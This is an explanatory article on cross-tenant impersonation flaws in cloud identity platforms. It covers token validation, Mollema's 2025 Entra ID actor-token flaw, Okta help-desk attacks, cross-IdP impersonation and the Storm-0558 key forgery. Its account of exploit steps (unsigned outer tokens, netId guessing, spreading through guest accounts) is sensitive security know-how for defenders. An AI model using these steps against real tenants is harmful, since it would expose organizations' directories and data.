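# Cross-tenant impersonation vulnerabilities in cloud identity platforms

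## How a shared identity platform keeps its customers apart

A cloud identity platform is an online service that handles logins for other organizations. When an employee opens the company's email, payroll system or code repository, the platform checks who the person is and confirms it to that application. Microsoft Entra ID (Azure Active Directory until 2023), Okta, OneLogin and Google Workspace each use shared software to do this for thousands of customers. A cross-tenant impersonation vulnerability is a mistake in that software that lets an outsider act as another organization's user or administrator without the user's password. The organization cannot read or repair the faulty code. This matters most to organizations with the most to lose from a break-in, such as an AI laboratory guarding its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

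An identity provider is a service that verifies who users are, and a relying application is one that admits users based on that verification. A company that uses an identity provider can set its login rules in one place, instead of keeping a separate list of passwords in every application and removing departing employees from each. This arrangement also concentrates risk. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) warn in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, that a failure to protect the provider's keys or check its statements can expose many applications at once.

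Each customer of the platform has a tenant, which is a separate share of the service with its own users, settings and administrators. Tenants need not be physically separate. The same programs answer requests from all of them and use checks to keep them apart. Providers build their services this way because a separate installation for every customer would mean many more machines to run and versions to update. Sharing code also means that one fix protects every customer, but one mistake exposes them all. Customers also want some access between tenants, for instance to invite a supplier's staff as guests. Microsoft describes employee tokens as interchangeable across tenants wherever the underlying trust relationships permit it, so the platform cannot refuse all traffic between tenants and must distinguish what is permitted from what is forbidden.

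The customer has a limited role in this. In Galluzzo and Regenscheid's example division of duties for online software, the provider alone runs the core identity service and issues and signs tokens. The customer configures access policies, decides who may use which application and sets up multifactor authentication, which requires a further proof of identity, such as a security key. Both monitor and respond to incidents.

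### One login from start to finish

Suppose Ana works for a company with its own tenant, tenant A, and wants to open the payroll application. Details vary between products, but the login usually runs as follows.

1. Ana opens the payroll application in her browser and asks for her payslip.
2. The application has no record of a current login, so it redirects her browser to the identity provider.
3. The provider looks up the rules that apply to payroll and asks Ana to prove who she is.
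4. Ana enters her password and touches her security key. The provider writes a token, a short digital statement about who is calling, and signs it.
5. Ana's browser delivers the token to the payroll application, which validates it and consults its own list of permissions.
6. The application shows Ana her payslip.

The payroll application never receives Ana's password. It accepts the token instead, and if the token is the common "bearer" type, the application requires no further proof from whoever presents it. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* point out that an attacker who captures or manufactures a valid bearer token could therefore impersonate the user at that application.

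Most large systems also let the application check a token without asking the provider whether it issued the token. This keeps logins fast across many services, but it also means that a forged token need never pass through the provider's systems. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a safer method for high-risk uses, in which the application fetches the token directly from the provider and so has a chance to notice one that the provider never issued.

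An ID token records that a user has logged in. An access token lets a program call an API, the interface through which software requests data or actions from a service. Both are short-lived. According to Microsoft, Entra ID by default gives each access token a random lifetime of between 60 and 90 minutes, and this variation spreads out the demand for new tokens.

### What the application has to check

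With most of its fields removed, Ana's token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.provider.example/tenant-a",
  "aud": "payroll-app",
  "tid": "tenant-a",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "exp": 1767225600
}
+ signature
```

Each field is a claim. From the top, the claims give the issuer, the audience (the application the provider made the token for), the tenant, the subject (Ana) and the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The provider computes the signature from the whole statement with a secret signing key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the signature is authentic and the claims are unaltered, but not to make a new signature.

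Token validation is the set of checks the application makes before it accepts the token. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) specifies most of these checks for the widely used login standard OpenID Connect. Microsoft's *Secure applications and APIs by validating claims* adds the tenant check.

| Part of the token | What the application checks | What can go wrong without the check |
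|---|---|---|
| Signature | It matches a public key of the expected provider | Anyone can write a token in any user's name |
| Issuer | It is exactly the provider on which the application relies | An attacker can set up a provider and vouch for anyone |
| Audience | It includes this application | The operator of a trivial application can take a visitor's token and use it at payroll |
| Tenant | It is the tenant that owns the data | A genuine user of tenant B can reach tenant A's data |
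| Subject | This particular user has permission | Any employee can open what only a few should see |
| Expiry | The time has not passed | A thief can use an old token indefinitely |

Entra ID signs tokens for many tenants with the same set of keys, so a valid signature shows that Entra ID issued the token but not which tenant it was issued for. The application has to determine the tenant from the issuer and tenant claims, and Microsoft asks developers of multi-tenant applications to check that the two agree. The application inserts the tenant identifier from the token into a template for the issuer's address and requires the result to match the issuer claim exactly. It must also check the signing key, because Microsoft labels each public key with the issuer that may use it, and some keys are valid only for personal accounts. An application that ignores the label could accept a company employee's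 token signed with a key meant for consumers.

The subject claim has a similar weakness, because different people in two tenants can have the same identifier, such as "ABC123". NIST therefore requires applications to always consider a subject identifier together with the provider that issued it. On Entra ID, the lookup must also include the tenant. Email addresses are not a substitute, since tenant administrators can sometimes set them to any value. Microsoft warns that an application that checks only for the correct tenant and the presence of some identifier may also admit every automated account in that tenant. If a program is acting on a user's behalf, the application must check that the program, which Microsoft calls the actor, has permission too.

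Providers could depend less on these comparisons by giving each tenant its own signing key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft would have providers to US federal agencies restrict each key to the smallest reasonable group, such as a single tenant, and make it unusable outside that group. It recommends replacing keys shared between tenants at least every 30 days and single-tenant keys at least every three months.

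Microsoft's published rules for separating tenants cover applications that customers and outside developers build, but exclude Microsoft's own APIs. Outsiders cannot apply the rules to tokens for Microsoft Graph, the main interface to data in Entra ID and Microsoft 365, because those tokens have a proprietary format. Customers therefore cannot confirm from this documentation that Microsoft's own services keep tenants separate.

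### Where cross-tenant impersonation can arise

Cross-tenant impersonation means acting as a user of one tenant from outside it, without that user's credentials, because the platform fails to keep tenants apart. The failure can occur in the service that issues tokens, the service that accepts them, or the process for deciding who owns an account or domain.

An attacker may obtain the issuing service's signing key, or the service's login code may accept faulty evidence of the caller's identity. Tokens signed with a stolen key look legitimate. Galluzzo told Fierce Network, in *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that a key compromise makes attacks much harder to detect and handle.

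Isolation can fail at the service that accepts a token. The attacker may hold a genuine token that the provider issued for the attacker's own tenant, and the service does not compare that tenant with the one whose data the caller requests. In the Entra ID actor-token flaw of 2025, for example, an older Microsoft API failed to check properly where a token had originated, as the flaw's discoverer explains in *One Token to rule them all*.

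Before a provider issues any token, a person, or more often a program, has to decide that an account belongs to a certain person and that a domain such as example.com belongs to a certain company. If an attacker gets past this ownership check, the provider will issue correctly signed tokens to the wrong person, and even an application that examines every claim may be deceived. Push Security's *Cross-IdP impersonation* reports that Google once let people log in to outside applications with newly created accounts before they had shown that they owned the domain. Google has since fixed this.

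### Similar attacks outside the definition

A stolen password has much the same result for the victim as cross-tenant impersonation, but it doesn't breach the platform's separation of tenants, because the attacker supplied the evidence that the provider asked for. An administrator's misconfiguration, such as a rule that gives guests access to confidential files, doesn't breach it either, because the software followed an unwise instruction.

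Stolen vendor credentials are easier to mistake for a platform flaw, because they can open many tenants at once. A software vendor often registers one application with Entra ID and holds a single credential for it, which works in the tenant of every customer that consents to the application's access. Fernando reports in *Entra Multi-Tenant App Mistakes Every SaaS Builder and Admin Should Know* (2026) that intruders used the credential of ConnectWise's Cloud Backup application to sign in to customers' tenants on 15 October 2026, and that the security firm Huntress has confirmed 173 of these tenants. All of these customers had consented to the application's access. A separate registration for each customer would have confined a leaked credential to one tenant, but it would have required more engineering work.

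Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) uses the phrase in its title for a different kind of attack, which began with a telephone call. The callers persuaded help-desk staff at several US companies to reset the multifactor authentication of Super Administrators, who hold the highest role in an Okta tenant. After taking over such an account, the intruders added a second identity provider that they ran themselves. Okta offers this feature, inbound federation, for purposes such as joining the systems of two merging companies. The intruders then changed a username in their own provider to match a real employee's and logged in to the company's applications as that employee. The attacks did involve impersonation across two tenants, but Okta's software was carrying out changes made from an administrator's account, and the victims could have prevented them with stricter help-desk checks and login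 rules. The vulnerabilities discussed here can be exploited without first taking over an administrator's account in the victim's tenant.

Cross-IdP impersonation, a term from Push Security, avoids the victim's main identity provider (IdP). The attacker registers an employee's work address with a second provider that the company does not use, gets around its address check, and logs in through it to an application where the employee already has an account. A 15-year-old researcher showed how this could work with Apple as the second provider. Many companies forward their support address to Zendesk, a customer-service system, where the researcher could read support tickets by spoofing email. The researcher could therefore also read the verification message Apple sent to a support address, and use the resulting Apple account to enter the company's Slack workspace. The researcher contacted hundreds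 of affected organizations.

The attack depends on applications that attach a new login method to an old account without asking for the original one. Push Security tested applications popular among its customers and found that three in five required no re-verification by default. Dan Green of Push Security told Help Net Security, for *Cross-IdP impersonation bypasses SSO protections*, that this weakness was probably more consequential than the ease of registering with a new provider. Push Security counts Google's domain error as cross-IdP impersonation, but it also fits the definition of a platform failure, since Google itself vouched for people who had not shown that they owned the domain.

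### Administrators, login rules and logs

How much an impersonator gains depends on whom they impersonate. The most powerful role in an Entra ID tenant is Global Administrator, whose holders can change any user, application or setting. *One Token to rule them all* explains that they can also grant themselves rights over the company's servers and storage in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and create accounts with access to the company's email and files.

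Conditional Access lets Entra ID customers set rules for when a login may go ahead. A company might admit administrators only from laptops it manages, or require a security key for payroll. In Ana's login, the rules take effect at step 3, before the provider writes a token, so they don't apply to someone who forges a token or gets one by a route that skips this step. Fernando notes that even in ordinary use, customers cannot apply the rules to a vendor's shared application, though they can monitor its sign-ins and switch it off.

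After an intrusion, the customer depends on several kinds of logs. Sign-in logs record attempts to log in, including details such as the device and network address. Audit logs record changes, such as a new administrator or a reset password. The 2023 attacks left traces of both types in Okta's records, which can show a login through an anonymizing service and the creation of a new identity provider. API logs record individual requests to a service, including requests that only read data. They are needed because an intruder can copy a list of every user and security setting without changing anything, which leaves no entry in the audit log. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, analyzing account activity and the provider's logs was the only way to detect many real cases of token compromise.

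In public notices of such flaws, a CVE is a public identifier for a single vulnerability, and a CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10. Administrators treat a new CVE in software their company runs itself as a prompt to install an update, but when the flaw is in a cloud platform, they may have nothing to install. Microsoft put its first fix for the actor-token flaw into production on 17 July 2025, and the identifier CVE-2025-55241 followed on 4 September.

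## The Entra ID actor-token flaw of 2025

CVE-2025-55241 allowed anyone with an Entra ID tenant to act as a user of almost any other tenant, including a Global Administrator. The attack combined actor tokens, a powerful kind of token that Microsoft's services used among themselves, with an old API that did not check which tenant a token came from. Dirk-jan Mollema, a security researcher and founder of Outsider Security, discovered the flaw in July 2025 and demonstrated it between test tenants. Microsoft fixed it three days after his report and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

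### How Mollema found the flaw

Since 2019 Mollema had studied how an intruder who controls a company's own servers could move into its Entra ID tenant. Many companies keep an older directory of users on their premises and synchronize it with Entra ID. The account that synchronized the two had broad permissions in the cloud, and Mollema found several ways to misuse them. Microsoft reduced these permissions in August 2024. According to the slides of his talk, also called *One Token to rule them all*, he then looked for other software on company premises that communicated with Entra ID.

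Mollema settled on Exchange, Microsoft's email server. In a hybrid setup, a company keeps some mailboxes on its own Exchange server and others in the cloud version, Exchange Online. Setup used to add a certificate to the tenant's service principal for Exchange Online, the local record that represents the application in that tenant. With this certificate, the company's server could log in to Entra ID as if it were Exchange Online. When Mollema tested the connection, he found an unfamiliar credential from an old Microsoft component called the Access Control Service. It was an actor token, a signed token that Microsoft services used among themselves to act on behalf of users.

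An intruder who took over a company's Exchange server could use such a token to impersonate every user in that company's tenant when calling Exchange Online or SharePoint Online, where Microsoft 365 keeps shared files. Mollema planned to present this at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in the summer of 2025. On 12 July, while preparing his demonstration, he tried requesting an actor token for Azure AD Graph, the predecessor of Microsoft Graph. This API can read and change an Entra ID directory. The request succeeded, so an intruder who controlled a company's Exchange server could create Global Administrators in its tenant. Mollema decided to report this to Microsoft.

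While writing the report on 14 July, he tried some variations. In one, he used an actor token from his own tenant but changed the tenant identifier in the rest of the request to that of another test tenant, where none of his test accounts existed. He expected the API to deny access, but it returned an error that the user did not exist, which suggested that it had accepted the token and then looked for the user. He looked up a real user in the second tenant, tried again and received the data he requested. He repeated the test in a few more tenants to make sure. Then he used a guest account to look up a Global Administrator, and acted as that administrator.

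### A signed token inside an unsigned one

Suppose Exchange Online needs to look something up in the directory of Ana's company on her behalf. It first obtains an actor token from Entra ID. The token identifies Exchange Online as the caller and includes a claim, `trustedfordelegation`, that permits it to act as other people. Exchange then writes a second token around the first and names Ana in it. Mollema calls this outer layer an impersonation token. With most fields removed and readable names in place of the long identifiers, the two layers look roughly like this:

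```
{
  "aud": "azure-ad-graph@tenant-a",
  "nameid": "Ana's netId",
  "actortoken": {
    "iss": "entra-id@tenant-a",
    "aud": "azure-ad-graph@tenant-a",
    "nameid": "exchange-online@tenant-a",
    "trustedfordelegation": "true"
  } + signature from Entra ID
}
no signature
```

Entra ID signs the inner actor token, but the outer token is unsigned, and Exchange can write it without contacting Entra ID. A single actor token is therefore enough to act as Ana or anyone else in the company, with a new outer token for each person. The actor token lasts 24 hours, far longer than an ordinary access token. The outer token in Mollema's published example expires after five minutes, but this hardly limits a caller who can write another.

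The signature on the inner token shows that Entra ID vouched for Exchange. Nothing in either layer shows that Ana logged in or requested anything. The design therefore relied on every holder of such an actor token being trustworthy.

The decoded actor token in *One Token to rule them all* has a signature from Entra ID, and any change to the token's claims would have made that signature invalid. Several reports nevertheless treated actor tokens as unsigned, including those in The Stack and Practical 365, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators. Practical 365 concluded that Microsoft could not easily detect tampering with the tokens. Petri's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID Flaw Exposed Global Tenants to Cross-Tenant Attacks* said that they could not be revoked early because they lacked a signature. But a signature does not ensure early revocation, since a service that validates tokens by itself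 may go on accepting a signed token after the issuer has withdrawn it. The error also suggests the wrong repair, because the attacker's actor token was genuine, and Azure AD Graph could have checked its signature perfectly and still let the attacker in.

### The missing comparison

Both layers contain a tenant identifier. In legitimate use the two match, because Exchange gets an actor token for Ana's tenant and uses it to access data in that tenant. An attacker with an actor token from tenant B could put it inside an outer token that named tenant A and a user there. Azure AD Graph accepted the actor token as genuine, read the tenant and user from the outer token, and responded as though Exchange were calling on that user's behalf.

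Comparing the two identifiers would have stopped this. Checking the signature was not enough, because Entra ID's tenants share signing keys. Microsoft asks outside developers to perform this kind of tenant check, but one of its own APIs lacked it. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official CVE record, classifies the error as improper authentication.

Microsoft's national clouds are separate deployments that sign tokens with their own keys, so an actor token from the public cloud would probably have failed the signature check there. Mollema could not test this because he had no access to a tenant in any national cloud. He thinks the attack would probably have worked between two tenants in the same national cloud, but says that this is speculation.

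### What an attacker needed

An attacker needed a tenant of their own, the victim's tenant identifier and the netId of one user in the victim's tenant.

The attacker's tenant did not need a hybrid Exchange server, because its administrator could add a credential directly to the service principal for Exchange Online. Mollema's slides list four other Microsoft services that could request actor tokens this way: Skype for Business Online, SharePoint Online, Dataverse and Microsoft Dynamics ERP. Microsoft had significantly reduced the number of such services since he first raised the issue in 2019. Applications from other companies could also request actor tokens, but those tokens had `trustedfordelegation` set to false. Mollema told The Stack that working out the protocol had taken some effort, but that requesting the token in a trial tenant would have been trivial for an attacker who knew about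 it.

Tenant identifiers are public, and anyone can look one up from a company's domain name.

A netId is a number that Entra ID gives to each user account. Mollema believes it is left over from the software behind Microsoft's consumer accounts. Azure AD Graph identified the user by netId alone, ignoring the username and email address in the outer token, which Mollema set to a dummy value. Microsoft did not treat netIds as secrets. Ordinary Entra ID tokens contain the user's netId under another name, so a token in a screenshot or log file exposed it, even if the token had expired or someone had obscured its signature. Intruders who had kept tokens from an earlier break-in could have returned to the same tenant immediately, as long as the account still existed.

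An attacker without an old token could guess a user's netId. Entra ID assigns netIds in sequence, so a newly created account's netId indicates the rough range of those given to other recent accounts. When Mollema compared the netId of a new user in his own tenant with those of the newest users in several other tenants, the differences ranged from 100,000 to 100 million.

An attacker needed fewer guesses to find a user in a larger organization. If N users are scattered over R consecutive numbers, they divide the range into N + 1 gaps with an average length of about R/(N + 1), so an attacker who counts upward from the bottom reaches the first user after about that many guesses. That is about 100,000 guesses for 1,000 users in a range of 100 million, and about nine million for ten users. At an assumed 1,000 guesses a second, the search would take less than two minutes for the larger organization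 and about two and a half hours for the smaller one. This fits Mollema's own estimate of minutes to hours for any tenant.

Any account found this way was enough, because an ordinary user can read the directory, including the list of Global Administrators and their netIds. The attacker could then use the same actor token to write a new outer token in an administrator's name.

### From one tenant to the next

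Guest accounts offered a faster way to find netIds. When a company invites someone from another organization, Entra ID creates a guest account in the company's tenant. To link it to the person's account in their home tenant, Entra ID stores the home account's netId on the guest account, where other users can read it.

Suppose Ana accepted an invitation to become a guest in a supplier's tenant. Anyone who could read the supplier's directory could find her netId there and use the flaw to impersonate her in her own company's tenant, where she had a full account that could list other users. The attack therefore ran in the opposite direction to her guest access. Her company could have refused all guests and still been exposed, because its own employees were guests elsewhere. A guest could also attack the host tenant, because the default settings let guests look up the netId of any user there whose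 username they knew.

Each newly reached tenant would have contained guests from other tenants, which the attacker could then reach as well. According to Mollema, each step took two API calls and left no log entry. If, hypothetically, every tenant led to five new ones, an attacker starting from one tenant would have access to about 490,000 after eight rounds. In practice, growth would slow as the same organizations turned up repeatedly. Mollema estimates that an attacker with a single actor token could have gathered within minutes the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants.

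Microsoft's tenant would probably have been among the first compromised. Its consultants are often guests in customers' tenants, so an attacker could have read their netIds there. Many of the service companies that run Microsoft products for others have guest accounts in Microsoft's tenant, so the attacker could then have moved into those companies' tenants and on to their customers'.

Mollema extrapolated the speed of this spread from the guest lists he had seen in his clients' tenants, and nobody has demonstrated it. He showed that each step worked, but he tested the steps only in his own tenants and did not access data without authorization. Microsoft asked him on 15 July to stop testing.

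### Login rules and logs

Conditional Access could not stop the attack because no login took place in the victim's tenant. Entra ID issued the actor token in the attacker's tenant, to a client posing as Exchange, and the attacker wrote the outer token. Mollema notes that no other setting would have protected the victim either.

The victim's logs were also of little use for most of the attack. The table shows what a customer could have seen in July 2025.

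| What the attacker did | What appeared in the victim's logs |
|---|---|
| Requested an actor token | Nothing. Entra ID did not log the request, and a log entry would have belonged to the attacker's tenant anyway |
| Wrote an outer token | Nothing. This happened on the attacker's own computer |
| Guessed netIds | Nothing |
| Read the directory | Nothing. Azure AD Graph had no request log that customers could generally use |
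| Changed the directory | Usually an entry in the audit log, under the name of the impersonated administrator |
| Logged in later with a newly created account | An ordinary sign-in entry |

An attacker could have read a company's directory without leaving a record. The directory contains users' personal details, group and role memberships, Conditional Access rules and application permissions. It can also contain BitLocker keys, which unlock the encrypted disks of Windows computers. To reach the company's email or its Azure resources, which at an AI lab might include model weights, the attacker would have had to use a Global Administrator's powers to make changes, and changes usually left a record.

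Defenders could look for a mismatch in the audit log. Because an actor token involves both an application and a user, the entry for a change paired the administrator's username with the display name of a Microsoft service, such as "Office 365 Exchange Online". An employee who glanced at the entry would have thought that a real administrator had made the change.

Mollema published a search for such entries, which he developed with the researchers Fabian Bader and Olaf Hartong. It looks in the audit log for changes attributed to a user whose display name matches one of the five Microsoft services mentioned above. It excludes one routine tenant setting, and it excludes operations on groups because some of these services legitimately use actor tokens to create groups for users. These exclusions reduce false alarms, but they would also hide an intruder who only added an account to a powerful group.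 The search covers only the period for which a customer has kept audit logs, and Mollema published it two months after the fix.

### Repair and severity score

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July | Mollema finds that Azure AD Graph accepts actor tokens |
| 14 July | He discovers that they work across tenants and reports it, and Microsoft opens a case |
| 15 July | He sends more details of the impact, and Microsoft asks him to stop testing |
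| 17 July | Microsoft puts a fix into production worldwide |
| 23 July | Microsoft confirms that it has resolved the flaw |
| 6 August | Microsoft stops issuing actor tokens for Azure AD Graph to callers that use a service principal's credentials |
| 4 September | Microsoft publishes CVE-2025-55241 |
| 17 September | Mollema publishes his full account |

Tom Gallagher, vice president of engineering at the Microsoft Security Response Center, told The Stack that the July fix corrected the faulty validation logic across the company's cloud. The August restriction stopped customers from adding a credential to a Microsoft service in their own tenant and using it to get an actor token for Azure AD Graph. This blocked the first step of the attack and left these tokens essentially to Microsoft's internal services.

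Microsoft first gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.0, which assumed high attack complexity, according to the change history in OpenCVE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025). The record now rates the complexity as low, with the other ratings unchanged, and the score is 10.0, the maximum. Paul Robichaux reports in Practical 365 that Microsoft had defended the higher complexity rating by saying that identifying netIds took "measurable effort", and that security specialists largely disagreed. The specialists had the better argument, because netIds are sequential numbers that a short program can guess, and an attacker who used guest accounts did not need to guess them at all.

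Robichaux also writes that Microsoft argued the score down from 10.0 to between 8.7 and 9.0. The figure of 8.7 may be a misunderstanding. CVSS has a base score, which describes the flaw, and an optional second score, which adjusts the base score for later circumstances. The record lists attack code as unproven, which multiplies the base score by 0.91, and an official fix as available, which multiplies it by 0.95. This turns 10.0 into 8.645, which CVSS rounds up to 8.7.

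CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds its own ratings to such records, and it also changed its assessment after Mollema explained the attack. On 5 September it listed no exploitation and rated the attack as not automatable. By 23 September, six days after Mollema's account appeared, it listed a proof of concept and rated the attack as automatable.

### Whether anyone used it

Gallagher told The Stack that Microsoft had found no evidence of abuse. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* attributes this finding to both Microsoft and Mollema, but Mollema was passing on what Microsoft's internal telemetry had shown, so both attributions rest on a single search by the company responsible for the flaw.

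Robichaux asks how Microsoft could know, when the use of actor tokens left no logs. Microsoft may have had operational records of requests to Azure AD Graph that customers could not see. If these included the tenant from both layers, a mismatch would have been easy to find. But Gallagher's statement did not describe what the telemetry recorded or how far back it went, so customers could not judge whether the search covered the flaw's whole lifetime or only its last few weeks.

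Organizations could check for themselves whether anyone had changed their directory by running Mollema's search on the audit logs they still had, but they could not check whether anyone had read the directory. An empty result suggested that no one had added administrators or altered settings, though an attacker could still have copied the list of users or the login rules. Roei Sherman of the security firm Mitiga, whom Robichaux quotes, concluded that defenders still could not be sure whether attackers had used the flaw.

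The Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2025-55241 Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* said that customers did not need to do anything to resolve the flaw. Gallagher called it a "no-action CVE", which Microsoft had issued for transparency. Customers did have nothing to repair, but Robichaux recommended that they run the search and look for unexplained privileged accounts, new application credentials and changes to Conditional Access. His advice was sound, because fixing the API would not have removed an account that an intruder had created before 17 July.

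### The dispute over the design

Mollema called the missing check a bad oversight but directed most of his criticism at actor tokens themselves, which he thought "never should have existed". They worked as designed, but the design lacked almost every control he would have wanted. Entra ID kept no log when it issued them, and a service could impersonate a user without involving Entra ID. Nobody could revoke a token during its 24-hour lifetime. Conditional Access did not apply to them, and only the service that received a token could record its use. He doubted that the flaw would have had such a large impact and left so little evidence if the tokens had included ordinary safeguards.

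The tokens would have been dangerous even if Azure AD Graph had checked tenants correctly. Mollema notes in his slides that his own certificate for Exchange Online worked only in his tenant, while Microsoft has one that is valid in every tenant. An intruder who broke into Exchange Online itself might therefore have been able to impersonate customers' users. Mollema had considered this attack before July 2025, but it required running his own code on Microsoft's Exchange servers, which he had no way to do.

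Microsoft had already recognized the general problem. On 8 July, six days before Mollema's report, its deputy chief information security officer for Experiences and Devices described a program to remove high-privileged access from Microsoft 365. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) defines this as broad access to customer content that lets an application impersonate users without proof that a user is involved. If one application can fetch customers' files from another in this way, a stolen credential or leaked token exposes every user of the service.

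More than 200 engineers worked on the program. They reviewed how Microsoft 365 applications called one another, withdrew older login protocols that allowed impersonation, and moved the applications to newer ones with narrower permissions. For example, an application that needs to read a few SharePoint sites now receives permission for those sites instead of all of them. The engineers often had to redesign the software to keep existing features working. They also set up monitoring to find any remaining high-privileged access. By July 2025, according to Kannan, they had dealt with more than 1,000 cases.

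This figure is difficult to interpret without a total. Mollema complained in September 2025 that Microsoft had not disclosed how many services still used the old tokens. Robichaux asked why the Secure Future Initiative, the larger security effort that includes the program, had not found the flaw before an outsider did. Gallagher replied in general terms that Microsoft had sped up its existing work to retire the old protocol and was moving all its applications to standard identity software components.

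Microsoft was already removing the design that Mollema wanted it to remove, but had not finished. An old API that still accepted actor tokens was enough to expose other tenants.

### Azure AD Graph and actor tokens since the fix

Microsoft had planned to retire Azure AD Graph before Mollema tested it. It announced in 2019 that it would phase the API out, and later set 30 June 2023 as the date it would stop working. The API stayed in service after that date because many customers had not yet moved their applications to Microsoft Graph. In December 2024, Microsoft planned to retire it fully on 1 July 2025, two weeks before Mollema discovered the flaw. A few days before this deadline, *Important Update* (krbash, 2025) postponed the cutoff to early September for applications with extended access.

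The API was still available in 2026. Microsoft's migration guidance describes it as in a "phased retirement cycle". Elastic's *Azure AD Graph Activity Logs* reports that it still answers requests in most tenants, and that customers have to block it separately for each application because no single switch turns it off. Many have not done so because older scripts depend on it. Each postponement of the API's retirement kept some customers' software from breaking, but also left an old interface to every directory open for longer.

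Microsoft has tightened its restrictions on actor tokens. According to Mollema's slides, Exchange Online and SharePoint Online no longer accept them, and Microsoft's internal use seems to have declined further. Companies with hybrid Exchange must now give their own server a separate service principal so it no longer shares an identity with Exchange Online. A CISA emergency directive issued on 7 August 2025 prompted this change. Microsoft also planned to stop customers from using the Access Control Service with SharePoint Online on 2 April 2026. Actor tokens may still be in use, and customers cannot inspect Microsoft's internal traffic to find out.

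In early 2026 Microsoft introduced a log of requests to Azure AD Graph, which lets customers see some of the activity that was invisible to them in 2025. Customers have to switch the log on. According to jeffreyappel.nl, many defenders had wrongly assumed that the existing log for Microsoft Graph also covered the older API. Elastic tried the new log with ROADrecon, a program by Mollema that copies the contents of a directory through Azure AD Graph. The run, which would have left no log entries a year earlier, produced just over 2,000 in about a minute.

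The log may not work in every tenant. *Diagnostic Settings and Logging* (DeJesus, 2026) describes a tenant where it was switched on but stayed empty after 18 confirmed requests, while every other log arrived normally. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum said in May 2026 that the log did not appear to be generally available and might not record events in all tenants. Administrators who rely on it should therefore make a test request and check that it appears in the log.

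Even a working log might not reveal another flaw of this kind. The fields that Microsoft lists include the user, the application, the network address and the tenant where the caller made the request. None is specifically for the tenant that issued the caller's token, although the identity provider field might show it. Someone impersonating an administrator could then look much like the real one in the log, apart from an unfamiliar network address or an unusual number of requests.

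## Storm-0558: forged tokens used by a state-linked group in 2023

In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese state exploited a failure of token validation in Microsoft's cloud. It used forged tokens to get into the mailboxes of 22 organizations, including the US State Department, and 503 related personal accounts. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the 2025 actor-token flaw. The fullest account of the 2023 attack is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts that examined serious cyber incidents.

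Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 and renamed it Antique Typhoon in August 2024. Microsoft (2023) observed that the group's core working hours matched Monday-to-Friday office hours in China, and that it mainly targeted government bodies in the US and Europe and people connected to Taiwan and Uyghur interests. Google told the Board that it had connected at least one entity tied to the group with Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. The Aurora intruders wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems and how those companies managed their keys.

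The 2023 intrusion was possible because Storm-0558 held a Microsoft signing key for consumer accounts and because Exchange Online, the email service for organizations, accepted tokens signed with that key.

### A key past its retirement date

Microsoft has one login system for personal accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, and another for accounts that organizations manage in Entra ID. Each has its own signing keys, which should not work in the other. Providers normally isolate signing keys and replace them regularly, which makes them harder to steal and limits how long a stolen key works. Microsoft had automated this replacement for its enterprise keys, but its staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. They stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process, and they had no automatic alerts for old keys that were still valid.

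One of these keys dated from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Anyone who held it could forge tokens without logging in, but those tokens should have given access only to personal mailboxes.

### How a consumer key opened company mail

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the second condition to a shared endpoint introduced in September 2018. Customers wanted applications that could accept both personal and company accounts, so Microsoft made the public keys of both login systems available at a single web address. An application that used this endpoint had to check each key's scope, meaning which kind of account the key was valid for.

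Microsoft documented this requirement and supplied a software library that checked signatures but not scope. In 2022 the mail system began to use the shared endpoint. Its developers assumed that the library performed the whole validation, so they did not write a scope check.

If Storm-0558 had wanted to read Ana's company email, the failure would have worked roughly like this:

1. The group writes a token that names Ana and her company's tenant, and signs it with the consumer key.
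2. The mail service looks for the matching public key at the shared endpoint and finds it, because the list there includes consumer keys.
3. The library confirms that the signature is authentic.
4. The mail service should now compare the key's scope with the issuer named in the token, and reject a consumer key that vouches for a company employee. It skips this comparison and treats the caller as Ana.

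The library's result in step 3 was correct, but it showed only that the signature matched the key. The weakness probably dates from 2022, because a mail service that checked only enterprise keys would not have found the stolen one. That key should have been retired a year earlier.

A separate design flaw let the group renew its access without forging another token each time. In the web version of Outlook, the API that issued tokens for Exchange Online accepted a token it had issued earlier as grounds for issuing a new one.

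Microsoft does not know when Storm-0558 discovered that a consumer key could be used to access company email. It suspects that the group found out by trial and error. Microsoft told the Board that the group had worked in test tenants on bypassing Microsoft's security measures.

The security firm Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for many types of application, not only email. Some applications accepted consumer keys on purpose because they served personal accounts. Others may have accepted them by mistake, since Microsoft's partners built software with the same development kits. Microsoft was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the intruders had accessed only Exchange Online. That evidence is stronger for Microsoft's own services than for other companies' applications, which can accept a forged token without contacting Microsoft.

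### The mailboxes

Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The State Department found that the group had entered the accounts of staff who were preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. Outside the US, the group accessed accounts at four government entities, three private companies and four educational institutions. It also accessed 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of which were in the US.

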